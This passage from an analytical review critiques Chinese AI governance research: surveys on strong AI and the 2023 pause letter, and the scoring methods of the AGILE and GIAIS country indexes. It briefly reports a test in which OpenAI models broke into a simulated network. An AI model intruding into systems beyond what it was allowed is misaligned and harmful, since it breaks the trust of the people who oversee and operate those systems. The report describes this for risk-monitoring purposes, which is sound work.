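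The report is weakest on when strong AI will arrive. Respondents chose from a list of dates, and 2050 was the most popular choice, followed by "after 2120." The report adds up the answers and finds that 89.08% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. It compares this with a foreign survey in which the corresponding figure for AI researchers was 90% by about 2109, and suggests that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later. But "after 2120" has no end date, so the 89.08% appears to include everyone who gave any date. The figure shows that most respondents expected strong AI eventually, but does not show whether they expected it later than the foreign researchers did.

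The invited experts also estimated how far autonomous AI, meaning AI that can adapt to its surroundings, could advance by 2030 on a scale of animals. About 21% thought it would reach at most the level of a fruit fly, 16% a rat and 8% a marmoset, a small monkey. Another 27% thought there would be no autonomous AI by then. Only 5%, or three people, expected it to reach the human level. An AI system that wrote good essays but was worse than a rat at finding food in an unfamiliar place would be hard to place on such a scale.

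The larger problem is that the respondents were not representative of the Chinese population. AI researchers and developers made up 29% of the sample, far more than their share of the population. Statisticians can correct for this by giving each profession its proper weight, but weighting would not correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. Suppose 10% of people are keen on AI, and 90% of them want strong AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true level of support is 54%. If keen people are nine times as likely to fill in the questionnaire, they make up half the sample, and support appears to be 70%. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same way would still give 70%.

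It is hard to guess which way this pushed the answers on existential risk, because friends of AI ethics researchers may be unusually keen on AI, unusually worried about it, or both. The survey does show that many people in and around Chinese AI research took the danger of extinction seriously in 2021. This counts somewhat against Younas's view that the fear of AI as a powerful new species is mostly a Western narrative, although respondents could have picked up the idea from Western books and films.

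### The letter asking for a pause

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The center and the Center for Long-term AI put an anonymous questionnaire online within days, and by 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) reports the results. MIRI notes that the paper's lead author, Zeng, signed the letter.

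| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
| Pause all research on large AI models for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

The other 7% or so are unaccounted for. Adding the first two rows gives 33% in favor of some pause, against 31% opposed.

Supporters worried that nobody could explain or control models like GPT-4, that people would misuse them, and that they would cause unemployment or threaten human existence. Some asked what would happen if a model became conscious. Others said that development had moved faster than regulation. Another concern was that competition between countries made large models dangerous. The reported share of participants who raised it, 0.15%, is less than one person out of 566, so there is an error somewhere.

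Opponents and doubters gave several reasons. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that governments could regulate the models while companies went on developing them. Others thought a real stop was impossible and the letter was "just a show." A few thought large models were overrated and would never become dangerous. This last group shared the enthusiasts' view of the pause but little else, so the percentages are best read alongside the explanations.

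Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed a pause, a higher share than among other respondents, though over 27% supported some kind of pause. The report also describes the 45.71% as a share of all opponents, which can't be right because 45.71% of the 173 opponents is not a whole number of people. The figures do fit a group of 70 large-model practitioners, of whom 32 opposed a pause and 19 supported one. The group is small, but the support for a pause within it is notable because a pause would have interrupted these people's own work.

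The questionnaire also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. 90.81% of respondents said yes, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The authors call this a consensus and conclude that opponents of the pause see such a framework as the key to solving the problem. The answers don't show that much, because the question mentions no drawbacks and doesn't explain what the framework would contain. A respondent could have had in mind anything from a short checklist to a government license. Safety in general is easy to support, whereas opinion was divided on the pause, which had an obvious downside.

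Every respondent in psychology and cognitive science supported the framework, but there may have been very few of them. According to the report, 23.52% of this group expected large models to be bad for society, a share consistent with four people out of 17. Across the whole sample, 86% expected large models to benefit society, and 84% expected to benefit themselves.

This sample was probably even less representative of the general public than the 2021 one. About 92% of respondents already knew about large AI models and 85% had used related products, even though ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China at the time.

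American pollsters put a similar question to samples meant to reflect all US adults. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, an article about elite Chinese students' views of AI risk, reports an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. A version on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Survey*, adds that in YouGov polls 58% to 61% supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it, depending on the framing. YouGov mentioned in its question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities changed this to "some" technology leaders. The weaker wording may explain part of the gap between the two pollsters' results.

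American support for a pause looks much higher than the 33% in the Chinese survey, but Chinese respondents could also answer that a pause would not be effective, and 29.51% did. If all of them had supported a pause without that option, support would have been about 63%, slightly above the YouGov figures. If all of them had opposed it, support would have stayed at 33% and opposition would have risen to 60%. The extra option could therefore account for all of the difference between the two countries or very little of it.

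## Scoring countries on AI governance: the AGILE Index

The center's largest project is the AGILE Index, in which Zeng's team scores countries out of 100 on how they govern AI. The United States ranked first and China second in the February 2024 edition, and they swapped places in July 2025. The Chinese state funds the index, so the change invites suspicion. But the team publishes its scoring rules, which anyone can use to check its explanation for the change.

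### Governance that matches development

Zeng and colleagues start from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development." Too little governance lets AI harm people, and too much could stifle useful technology. They score each country on four pillars:

- Development level covers AI research, computing infrastructure and the AI industry.
- Governance environment covers recorded AI incidents, and how well governed and how digitized the country is in general.
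- Governance instruments are strategies, principles, laws, standards and participation in international agreements.
- Governance effectiveness covers public understanding and trust, the inclusion of women and poorer people, open models and data, and research on governance.

A country's total is the simple average of its four pillar scores, so it doesn't show whether governance matches development. Suppose two countries each score 60 for environment and 60 for effectiveness. One scores 90 for development and 30 for instruments, and the other scores 50 for both. The first has the mismatch the team warns about, but its total is 60, higher than the second's 55.

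Because of the averaging, a country's governance score also rises when it builds more data centers. A country without AI has little to govern, which is a good reason to compare AI development with governance, but not to add them together.

The index mostly concerns present harms and ordinary institutions. None of the 43 indicators in the 2025 edition deals only with catastrophic risk. The closest are a count of papers on AI safety and security and an indicator for joining international agreements, including declarations from the AI safety summits. The team measures readiness for safety problems in a separate index, GIAIS.

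### The 2024 and 2025 editions

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 14 | 40 |
| Dimensions | 18 | 17 |
| Indicators | 39 | 43 |
| First place | United States | China |
| Second place | China | United States |

The first 14 countries were the G7 (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and Italy), Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The 2025 edition covers countries from a wider range of income levels and regions.

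The team also added nine indicators, several of them on public opinion and on women's use of technology, so it must have dropped at least five old ones. Those missing in 2025 include government spending on AI, consumer protection law, and the number of projects listed by the AI for SDGs Think Tank. Dropping the project count was probably an improvement, given the gaps in the collection.

The definition of an AI law also became stricter. The 2024 edition's list of national legislation on AI included an executive order by President Biden and India's Information Technology Act of 2000, a general law on online activity. The 2025 rules normally exclude general technology laws.

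Zeng and colleagues posted the 2025 edition online on 10 July and revised it on 30 July. There appears to be no 2026 edition. In July 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published a rival index, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), which still used AGILE's 2025 edition for comparison.

### From raw data to a score

The index scores many of the governance instruments with yes-or-no questions. A country with a national AI strategy gets 100 points, and one without gets 0. All 40 countries have a strategy, so this indicator doesn't distinguish between them. The team also asks whether the strategy has a concrete plan, mentions training and addresses ethics.

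Legislation has three indicators. The first gives 100 points for a general AI law in force, 50 for a published draft or a law that has not yet taken effect, and 0 otherwise. South Korea got 50 because its law, passed in December 2024, was not due to take effect until January 2026. Indonesia planned a law but had published no draft, so it got 0. The second gives 100 if a country has rules on a particular kind of AI, such as self-driving cars, and 0 if it doesn't. The third does the same for data protection law that covers AI.

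Quantities such as the number of patents need a common scale. Zeng and colleagues use this formula for simple normalization:

score = 25 × (x − mean) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure and the mean is the average across all countries. Scores below 0 become 0, and scores above 100 become 100. If the mean is 40, σ is 20 and a country's figure is 60, its score is 25 × 20/20 + 50 = 75.

The team calls σ the "statistical variance," but it must mean the standard deviation, which measures how far figures typically lie from the mean. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so in the example it would be 400, and the country would score only 51.25. Using the variance would also make the score depend on the units. If the team recorded the same data in thousands, the figure would be 0.06, the mean 0.04 and the variance 0.0004. The formula would then give 1,300, which the cutoff would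 reduce to 100. With the standard deviation, the score is 75 in either unit.

The 2024 edition confirms this with a worked table on important machine learning systems. The table lists 44 systems for China, a mean of 32.1 and an "SDV" of 67.0. Using 67.0 as σ gives a score of about 54, which matches the table.

Simple normalization works badly when one country is far ahead. The United States had 255 systems and Britain, in second place, had 54. The American figure makes σ so large that everyone else ends up bunched together. For such data the team uses percentile-fit normalization. It scores all the countries, sets aside the highest scorers and scores the rest again among themselves, until it has four groups. The 2024 table compares the two methods:

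| Country | Systems | Simple score | Percentile-fit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 74 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 49 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 15 |
| Russia | 1 | 38 | 11 |

These figures fit a scale whose maximum drops by 25 points each round. The United States gets its score in the first round, and in the second the team seems to score the other 13 countries from 0 to 75. On that scale the formula becomes 18.75 × (x − mean)/σ + 37.5. The 13 countries have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 20, so China gets 18.75 × 29/20 + 37.5, or about 65.

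The method separates Germany from Japan more clearly. It also reduces the American lead over China from 46 points to 35, although the United States had almost six times as many systems. The method helps the runners-up on any indicator where one country is far ahead.

For many quantities, the team scores both the total and the amount per person or per unit of GDP, then averages the two scores. This is a reasonable compromise, since totals favor large countries and ratios favor small ones.

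When a country's figure is missing but the previous year's is available, the team multiplies the earlier figure by the average growth rate across all countries. Otherwise it uses the average of whatever related scores the country does have. For example, if a country scores 80 for how willing its businesses are to adopt AI but has no data on public attitudes, the team would score public attitudes as 80 too. This probably happens often, because the main opinion survey covers 32 countries and the index covers 40.

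### How much each measurement counts

The team averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into the total. Every item has the same weight as the others beside it, but a pillar with few dimensions gives each of them more influence. These are the resulting shares of the total:

| Measurement | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents (one indicator) | 12.5% |
| AI infrastructure (three indicators) | 8.3% |
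| Public and business acceptance of AI (four indicators) | 5.0% |
| National AI principles (one indicator) | 3.6% |
| All AI legislation (three indicators) | 3.6% |
| A general AI law (one indicator) | 1.2% |

A published list of principles, which is usually unenforceable, therefore counts as much as all of a country's AI legislation.

Suppose a country's score on the indicator for a general AI law falls from 100 to 50. The legislation dimension averages three indicators, so it falls by 16.7 points. The instruments pillar averages seven dimensions, so it falls by 2.4 points. The total falls by a quarter of that, or 0.6 points. A 50-point change in the incidents indicator would move the total by 6.25 points.

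This assumes that the team does not rescale the legislation dimension. It rescales most dimensions to a mean of 50, but not scores based on surveys and "tools," which presumably means the governance instruments. The real influence of each rescaled dimension depends partly on how spread out its scores are.

The large weight on incidents is a problem because the databases include only what people report. According to the OECD's incident monitor, recorded incidents rose more than twelvefold in 2023, right after ChatGPT appeared, and by another 104% in 2024. Some of this increase must be due to greater use of AI, but journalists were also paying much more attention to it. A country with a controlled press could get a better score because fewer of its failures reach a database. The United States accounted for 67% of the incidents involving the 14 countries in the 2024 edition and China for 9.3%,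 but the real difference is probably smaller.

### Results by tier, type and income

Zeng and colleagues divide the 40 countries of the 2025 edition into three tiers. China, the United States and Germany are among those above 60 points. The Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden are in the tier from 50 to 60, and the rest score below 50. They also sort countries into four types by comparing the pillars:

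- All-round Leaders, such as the United States, Singapore, China and Britain, score high on all four.
- Governance Overachievers, such as France, South Korea and Canada, are stronger on governance environment and instruments than on AI development and effectiveness.
- Governance Shortfallers, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, have developed AI faster than the instruments to govern it.
- Foundation Seekers, such as India and South Africa, score relatively low overall, especially on development and instruments.

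The types suit the team's principle better than the total score does, because they show where governance and development don't match. But the types may not be stable. In the 2024 edition, the team put China, the United States and Britain in a group with a notably weak governance environment. A year later, it described all three as scoring evenly. Many of the countries added that year have lower incomes, and comparison with them could have made the three look more even without any change in how they govern AI.

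Richer countries score higher overall:

| Pillar | High-income average | Average for other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Development level | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

These columns average 55 and 45. The development pillar accounts for 6 points of the 10-point difference, because richer countries have more AI. The instruments pillar adds 5 points, and the other two pillars together subtract 1. The team reports a positive correlation between total scores and GDP per person and suggests that development supports governance. That may be true, but the index would show some correlation anyway, because the development pillar makes up a quarter of the score.

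The team attributes the poorer countries' small lead on the last pillar partly to their greater acceptance of AI. In the survey the team uses, people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico trusted AI more than people in Sweden, the United States and France did.

### Why China passed the United States

Zeng and colleagues say the United States fell to second place mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation. As an example, they cite President Trump's revocation in January 2025 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI. They say the country was then drafting new comprehensive legislation, which lowered its indicator score.

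The scoring rules in the same document seem to contradict this. They give 100 points to a country with both a general AI law in force and others in development, with the United States as the example. The example may be left over from a draft written before the repeal, or the team may have counted another American law, in which case the repeal did not lower the US score on this indicator.

Even if the United States fell from 100 to 50, its overall score would drop by only about 0.6 points. It led China by 3.8 points in 2024, 72.3 to 68.5. Going from full marks to zero on all three legislation indicators would have lowered its score by 3.6 points, less than its lead. Legislation alone could explain the change only if China had also gained points there.

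China also had no obvious advantage on this indicator. The team lists China among the countries still drafting a national AI law, and a draft earns at most 50 points. China's rules on generative AI count instead under the indicator for particular kinds of AI. If the United States had dropped to 50, the two countries would have tied.

Changes to the index itself more likely explain much of the difference. One of the two indicators of AI's acceptance was based on public opinion in 2024, compared with three of the four in 2025, which should help China because people there are unusually positive about AI.

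Adding the new countries could also change how two existing countries rank against each other, even if neither one's data changed. Suppose country A leads B by 20 units on investment, B leads A by 15 units on patents, and σ is 20 for both measures. A's investment lead is worth 25 points and B's patent lead is worth 18.75, so A is ahead. If the new countries raise σ for investment to 40, A's investment lead shrinks to 12.5 points and B overtakes A.

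The team could settle this by scoring the original 14 countries on both years' data with a single set of rules. It compared some individual indicators whose definitions had stayed the same across years, but not the total scores. Without that comparison, the repeal is a poor explanation for the new ranking, and the change in rank is weak evidence that Chinese governance improved relative to American governance.

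The rules also leave out much of American regulation, because they exclude laws made by states and provinces. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a federal turn toward deregulation, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. State laws would be hard to weight fairly, since each applies to only part of the country, but a company operating in California must follow California law whether or not Congress acts.

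### Laws on paper and their effects

The indicators for laws and principles mostly measure whether a document exists, so a strict, well-enforced AI law and a vague, unenforced one both get 100 points. The team examines strategies a little more closely, which need measurable targets or specific actions to get full marks for implementation.

The 2024 edition answers this objection by saying that the effectiveness pillar will reflect how well countries carry out their policies. That would be a good answer if the pillar measured effects such as fewer wrongful arrests or faster compensation for victims, but it measures things like trust in AI, the share of older people online, and contributions to open-source software. These may be worth having, but most have little to do with whether a law works. People may trust AI because their government regulates it well, or because they haven't heard about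 its failures.

Some of the data are also less reliable than they appear. For the 2024 edition, the team used software to guess authors' gender from their names, and reported 1.2 men for every woman among Chinese AI authors, the most balanced ratio of the 14 countries. But the software couldn't identify the gender of 41% of the Chinese authors. It classified 32% as men and 27% as women. For scoring, the team assumes that 22.9% of unidentified authors are women. Under that assumption, China's ratio rises to about 1.75. China would still come first, but by a smaller margin.

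This could affect more than one indicator. In 2025, the inclusion dimension had four other indicators, which relied on OECD data and on a measure of the gender gap among Facebook users. China is not an OECD member and blocks Facebook, so it may lack some of these figures. The team's method would then fill the gaps from the indicators China does have, so guesses based on names could determine much of China's score on a dimension worth 5% of the total.

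The counts of governance research can include papers on other subjects. In the 2025 edition, an AI paper counts as governance research if its title contains a keyword from the team's list, which includes "privacy," "transparency" and "for human." The keyword "for human" would match a title such as "A Neural Network for Human Pose Estimation," although pose estimation means locating people's arms and legs in pictures.

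The 2024 team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "policy," which in machine learning also means the rule by which a system chooses its actions. To remove irrelevant papers, the team used a language model to turn each paper into a vector and then grouped similar papers. The 2025 method section doesn't mention this step.

The first edition put governance research at 3% to 4% of AI publications, while the second put it at 10.4% in 2020 and 14.4% in 2025. Most of the difference must come from the method, because the second edition's figure for 2020 is already about three times the first edition's estimate. The rise from 10.4% to 14.4% is better evidence of growing interest, as long as the team used the same keywords for every year.

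### Whether the team favors China

The team has a conflict of interest because it is grading the government that pays for its work. Zeng sits on the government committee that wrote China's national AI principles, and having such principles earns a country full marks on a dimension worth 3.6% of the total. The rule applies equally to every country, but a researcher who has spent years writing principles is likely to think they matter.

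The index also gives little weight to political freedom. It draws on the World Bank's governance indicators, including Voice and Accountability, which covers free expression and a free press. If each source counts equally within its indicator, this measure makes up about 0.35% of the total score. A team that worried more about government surveillance would probably have given it more weight.

Some evidence suggests that the team did not rig the result. The same team put the United States first in 2024, when the Chinese state was also funding the work, and it reported that China was toward the lower end of the 40 countries for general governance readiness. Most of the raw data come from outside organizations, and the team combines several sources for many indicators so that errors in one have less effect. It also published enough of its method for readers to find the problems with its explanation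 of the 2025 ranking, which someone trying to rig the result quietly would have had reason to avoid.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, another Chinese state institution, gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49 in its 2026 index of AI innovation, according to a state newspaper article, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu, 2026). The United States has ranked first in all seven years of the index. The index measures innovation rather than governance, so the result isn't directly comparable with AGILE's, but it shows that Chinese researchers can publish a ranking that is unflattering to China. The bigger worry with AGILE, as with LAIP, is that the team may have chosen what to measure to fit its own views.

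### Rival indexes

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) places AGILE alongside work by the OECD, Oxford Insights, Stanford and Tortoise Media. Some concentrate on investment and innovation, and others on ethics or government capacity. In the 2024 edition, Zeng's team scored six such indexes and assessment tools from 0 to 3 on how well they covered AGILE's own dimensions, and concluded that AGILE was unusually comprehensive. The comparison was bound to favor AGILE because its own dimensions were the criteria.

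The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to answering the complaint about laws on paper. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) explains that the second edition combines policy evidence with the work of civil society organizations and the wider conditions for responsible AI. For policies, researchers assess whether government frameworks exist, how good they are, and whether there is evidence that governments have acted on them. According to the accompanying report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), they also look at government abuse of AI. The report acknowledges that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well on other dimensions. Judging quality also leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a law exists.

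Fudan's index is the closest to AGILE in design. It covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. It normalizes scores differently, giving the best performer on each indicator 100 and the worst 0, after taking logarithms of very uneven data. The researchers fill gaps using figures from the most similar countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), an English summary, gives the United States 77.5 points, China 71.4 and every other country less than 60.

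The Fudan researchers write that their framework closely matches China's ideas about global AI governance. They present the results as evidence for a distinctive Chinese approach, although they rank China second.

The full report shows that the American lead comes from capability, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. The United States scored 95.9 in that category. On inclusiveness, which includes open models and aid to poorer countries, China scored 75.1 and the United States 60.4. Responsibility is probably the closest of the four categories to what most people mean by governance. The Fudan researchers ranked France first in it with 79.7, followed by China with 78.0 and the United States with 77.2.

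Which of the two countries ranks higher therefore depends on how much credit a governance index gives for having powerful AI. Their responsibility scores differ by less than a point, which is too small a gap to mean much, since changing a single indicator could reverse it.

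## Scoring countries on readiness for AI safety

Zeng, Lu and colleagues published the *Global Index for AI Safety* (GIAIS) on 7 February 2025, days before governments met in Paris for an AI summit. The same team released the second edition of the AGILE Index five months later. GIAIS gives 40 countries a score out of 100 for their readiness for AI safety problems, from cyberattacks to human extinction, and has a separate pillar for existential risk. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3) and Japan (66.6). Peru came last with 15.8.

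The center and the Center for Long-term AI published the report, a set of sixteen slides, on the AGILE Index site. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, hosts a copy. The slides have much less detail on scoring than the AGILE reports, and the team doesn't state how much each pillar counts. The calculations below assume equal weights, as in AGILE.

### The six pillars

| Pillar | Dimensions | Source of the scores |
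|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | A UN agency's cybersecurity index; the OECD's incident monitor |
| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks and laboratories | The team's search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | The team's search of public information |
| Research | Papers; patents | A computer science database; UN patent data |
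| International participation | Government; industry; academia and civil society | Ten declarations and meetings |
| Existential safety | Government; industry | The team's judgment; grades for AI companies |

The national institutions pillar has only one dimension, so a single fact can greatly change a country's ranking. Argentina came 13th with 27.9 points, ahead of Italy and India, although it took part in none of the ten international activities and the team found no relevant law or framework there. The team counts Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution, but the announcement it cites is about fighting cybercrime. Spanish and Chinese each use the same word for safety and security, which may explain why the team counted the unit. If the unit earned full marks, it supplied 16.7 of Argentina's points, and without it Argentina would have scored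 about 11 and finished below Peru.

The team found laws or frameworks in 17 countries but acknowledges that most of the laws are about cybersecurity and information security. The American entry is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyberattacks. South Korea's is also a cybersecurity bill, even though the country had already passed its general AI law.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not appear in the list. The team therefore credits France and the Netherlands with no law, and Sweden, Denmark and Belgium with neither a law nor a framework. This helps explain why the last three ranked below Indonesia and Thailand. It also makes it hard to assess the report's conclusion that developed countries are generally better prepared. The report also makes a smaller error in its list of nine countries with both a law and a framework. The main text includes New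 Zealand, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

The team measures international participation by counting how many of ten activities each country joined. The activities include the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, two agreements on military AI, and safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The United States joined all ten, Britain and Canada nine each, and China seven.

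Four of the ten items depend mainly on individuals. One is the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and the others are meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. A few well-connected professors can therefore earn their country four marks. Russia's only mark is for the extinction statement, which Zeng signed. Taking part shows that somebody in a country is paying attention, but it is weak evidence that the government could handle an emergency.

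### Sorting papers with a language model

Keywords are as ambiguous in safety research as in governance research, since "alignment" can also mean matching up photographs or DNA sequences. The team used keywords from the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, together with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to identify the database's papers on AI safety. Both the review and the model came out in January 2025, so the sorting took a few weeks at most. As with LAIP, the team does not report comparing the results with human readers' judgments.

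This produced about 33,000 papers. China accounted for 28.8% and the United States for 28.1%, while Germany and Britain had between 5% and 6% each. China's lead is 202 papers, which is too few to mean much. If the model had wrongly accepted 5% of the Chinese papers and 2% of the American ones, correcting the errors would put the United States ahead.

Singapore had the largest share of safety papers in its total AI output, at 9.1%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 8.3% and the United Arab Emirates at 7.7%. Saudi Arabia's share was only 217 papers.

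The team also sorted the papers into 13 subjects. The largest was alignment and value safety, followed by privacy and data security, and then the prevention of malicious use. The smallest was "control and agent safety", which sounds like the subject closest to losing control of AI. The team probably put some papers on that risk under alignment, so the number in this category is a poor measure of how much work there is on it.

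### No government plan, and no score above 40

The existential safety pillar is meant to measure whether governments and companies plan ahead for existential risk. Government planning makes up 60% of the score, and the team judged it absent in all 40 countries. Industry accounts for the other 40%, so no country can score more than 40 out of 100 on this pillar.

The industry scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in which a panel of experts graded six companies. None got better than a D+ for its existential safety strategy. On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0.

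Zeng's team doesn't explain how it turned these letter grades into country scores. One plausible way is to average the grades of each country's companies, divide by 4.3 and multiply by 40. For the United States, the average is (1.3 + 0.7 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, which gives 4.7 points.

| Country | Company grades | Estimated pillar score | Published total | Estimated total without the pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
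| United States | Anthropic D+, OpenAI D-, xAI F, Meta F | 4.7 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Britain | Google DeepMind D | 9.3 | 74.6 | 87.7 |
| China | Zhipu AI F | 0 | 72.7 | 87.2 |
| South Korea | None graded | 0 | 70.3 | 84.4 |

The pillar lowers every country's total but doesn't change the ranking. Near the top, it mainly widens Britain's lead over China, which is 1.9 points with the pillar and would be about 0.4 without it. Britain benefits because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to an American company. The team is inconsistent about this, since it gives Britain no mark in the participation table for the Seoul commitments, which Google signed.

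Averaging would also put Britain ahead of the United States on this pillar, because two failing American companies would pull down the country's score. If the team used each country's best company instead, the United States would lead with 12.1 points. Either way, 37 of the 40 countries had no graded company. A country without a frontier AI developer presumably gets the same zero as one whose developer failed, although the first has much less to plan for.

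The pillar would matter far more if one government got full marks for a plan, which would add 60 points to its pillar score and 10 to its total. South Korea would rise to 80.3, or Japan to 76.6, and either would overtake the United States.

It is unclear what such a plan would have to contain. The slides mention a "strategic approach" to existential risk but give no criteria and don't list the documents the team considered. A law allowing officials to halt a dangerous training run would presumably count. The Bletchley Declaration, which 23 of the 40 countries had joined, warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, but that warning does not amount to a plan. The finding is plausible, and the team applied it to China too. But a score of zero for all 40 governments does not distinguish a government that pays researchers to test AI for dangerous abilities from one that has done nothing.

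### Incident counts and news coverage

The governance environment pillar uses counts from the OECD's incident monitor, which rose sharply:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI incidents | 441 | 376 | 405 | 366 | 3,902 | 7,979 |
| Robustness and digital security | 280 | 238 | 227 | 215 | 2,274 | 3,804 |
| Safety | 82 | 48 | 84 | 70 | 813 | 1,868 |

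The 2024 total excludes the last part of the year but is still 21.8 times the 2022 total, which was the lowest in the table. The team adds the bottom two rows and concludes that about 74% of incidents directly concerned safety. This may count some incidents twice, because the monitor can give one incident both labels, as it did for an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks in December 2026.

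OECD's *Event Registry data* explains how the monitor worked until November 2024, the period the team's figures cover. Software processed about 150,000 English-language news articles a day, looking for sentences that connected a company, product or person with an AI incident. The definitions were broad enough that a simple statistical credit score could count as AI, and a danger that had not yet harmed anyone could count as an incident.

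In tests, 89% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 90% of the real incidents. But incidents are much rarer in the news than they were in the test data. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 AI news events a day now yield around ten incidents or hazards. If the software caught nine of those ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 990 events, about half of its detections would be wrong. The real error rate could be higher or lower, since the testers chose negative examples that resembled incidents.

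The OECD has since switched to language models and is reclassifying its older data. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in total in December 2026. The team's table adds up to 13,469 by October 2024, which would leave only about 6,000 for the following two years. Reclassification has probably removed many of the older entries, so the figure of 7,979 may no longer hold.

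The newer method also records events that harmed nobody. On 1 December 2026 the monitor listed a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices as a hazard. It classified a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network as an incident, the category for events that have already caused harm.

The growth in incidents also looks smaller when compared with the growth in AI news. The OECD's site describes incidents as a falling share of that news, but *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), by the monitor's developers, found the share stable. A stable share could mean that AI use, harm and news coverage all grew together. It could also mean that harm stayed level while journalists reported more on AI in general, including its failures.

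The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news stories, shows much slower growth. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that its entries grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, a factor of 2.25 over two years, compared with almost 22 in the team's figures. The volunteers may have missed some of the growth. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover, and that one frequent contributor sometimes stopped looking for articles on an incident for lack of time. Harm very likely increased, but these counts can't show by how much.

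AI incident databases rarely record some kinds of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Shocking output from a chatbot in the United States is much more likely to be recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also found that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

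As in the AGILE Index, fewer recorded incidents mean a higher score, so a country can benefit when the English-language press doesn't report its failures.

### Changes since February 2025

Company grades for existential safety have hardly changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D each and failed the other five companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, and failed six companies. One of the six was Mistral, so France now has a graded company but would gain no points from it. Under the conversion used above, the American pillar score would rise from 4.7 to about 6, and Britain's would stay the same.

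The 2026 report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger limits. It states that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk strategy, which gives some independent support to the GIAIS finding about governments.

Zeng was one of the seven experts who graded the companies in 2026. If his team used those grades in a new edition, some of the data would come from the team's own leader. The panel's biographies list him as a professor at Renmin University of China and don't mention the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so he may have changed his main post.

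The American safety institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The new names probably wouldn't affect either country's GIAIS score, because the pillar mainly measures whether an institution exists. Stanford HAI reports that government-backed institutes have spread to more countries.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, writes that the association's experts seem sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk, and that a speech by Xi Jinping suggests they may be influencing the leadership. Such influence could eventually lead to the kind of government planning that Zeng's team was looking for.

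More countries have also adopted AI laws and strategies, but many lack the means to enforce them. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from the EU-Africa Chamber, summarizes these findings from the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which uses data up to September 2025. Meanwhile, diplomats have shifted their focus toward the economic benefits of AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, traces the shift to the Paris summit and notes that a later G7 statement left out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats.

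There appears to be no second edition of GIAIS, so its published scores still describe the situation in early 2025.

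## Harmony, symbiosis and the center's own principles

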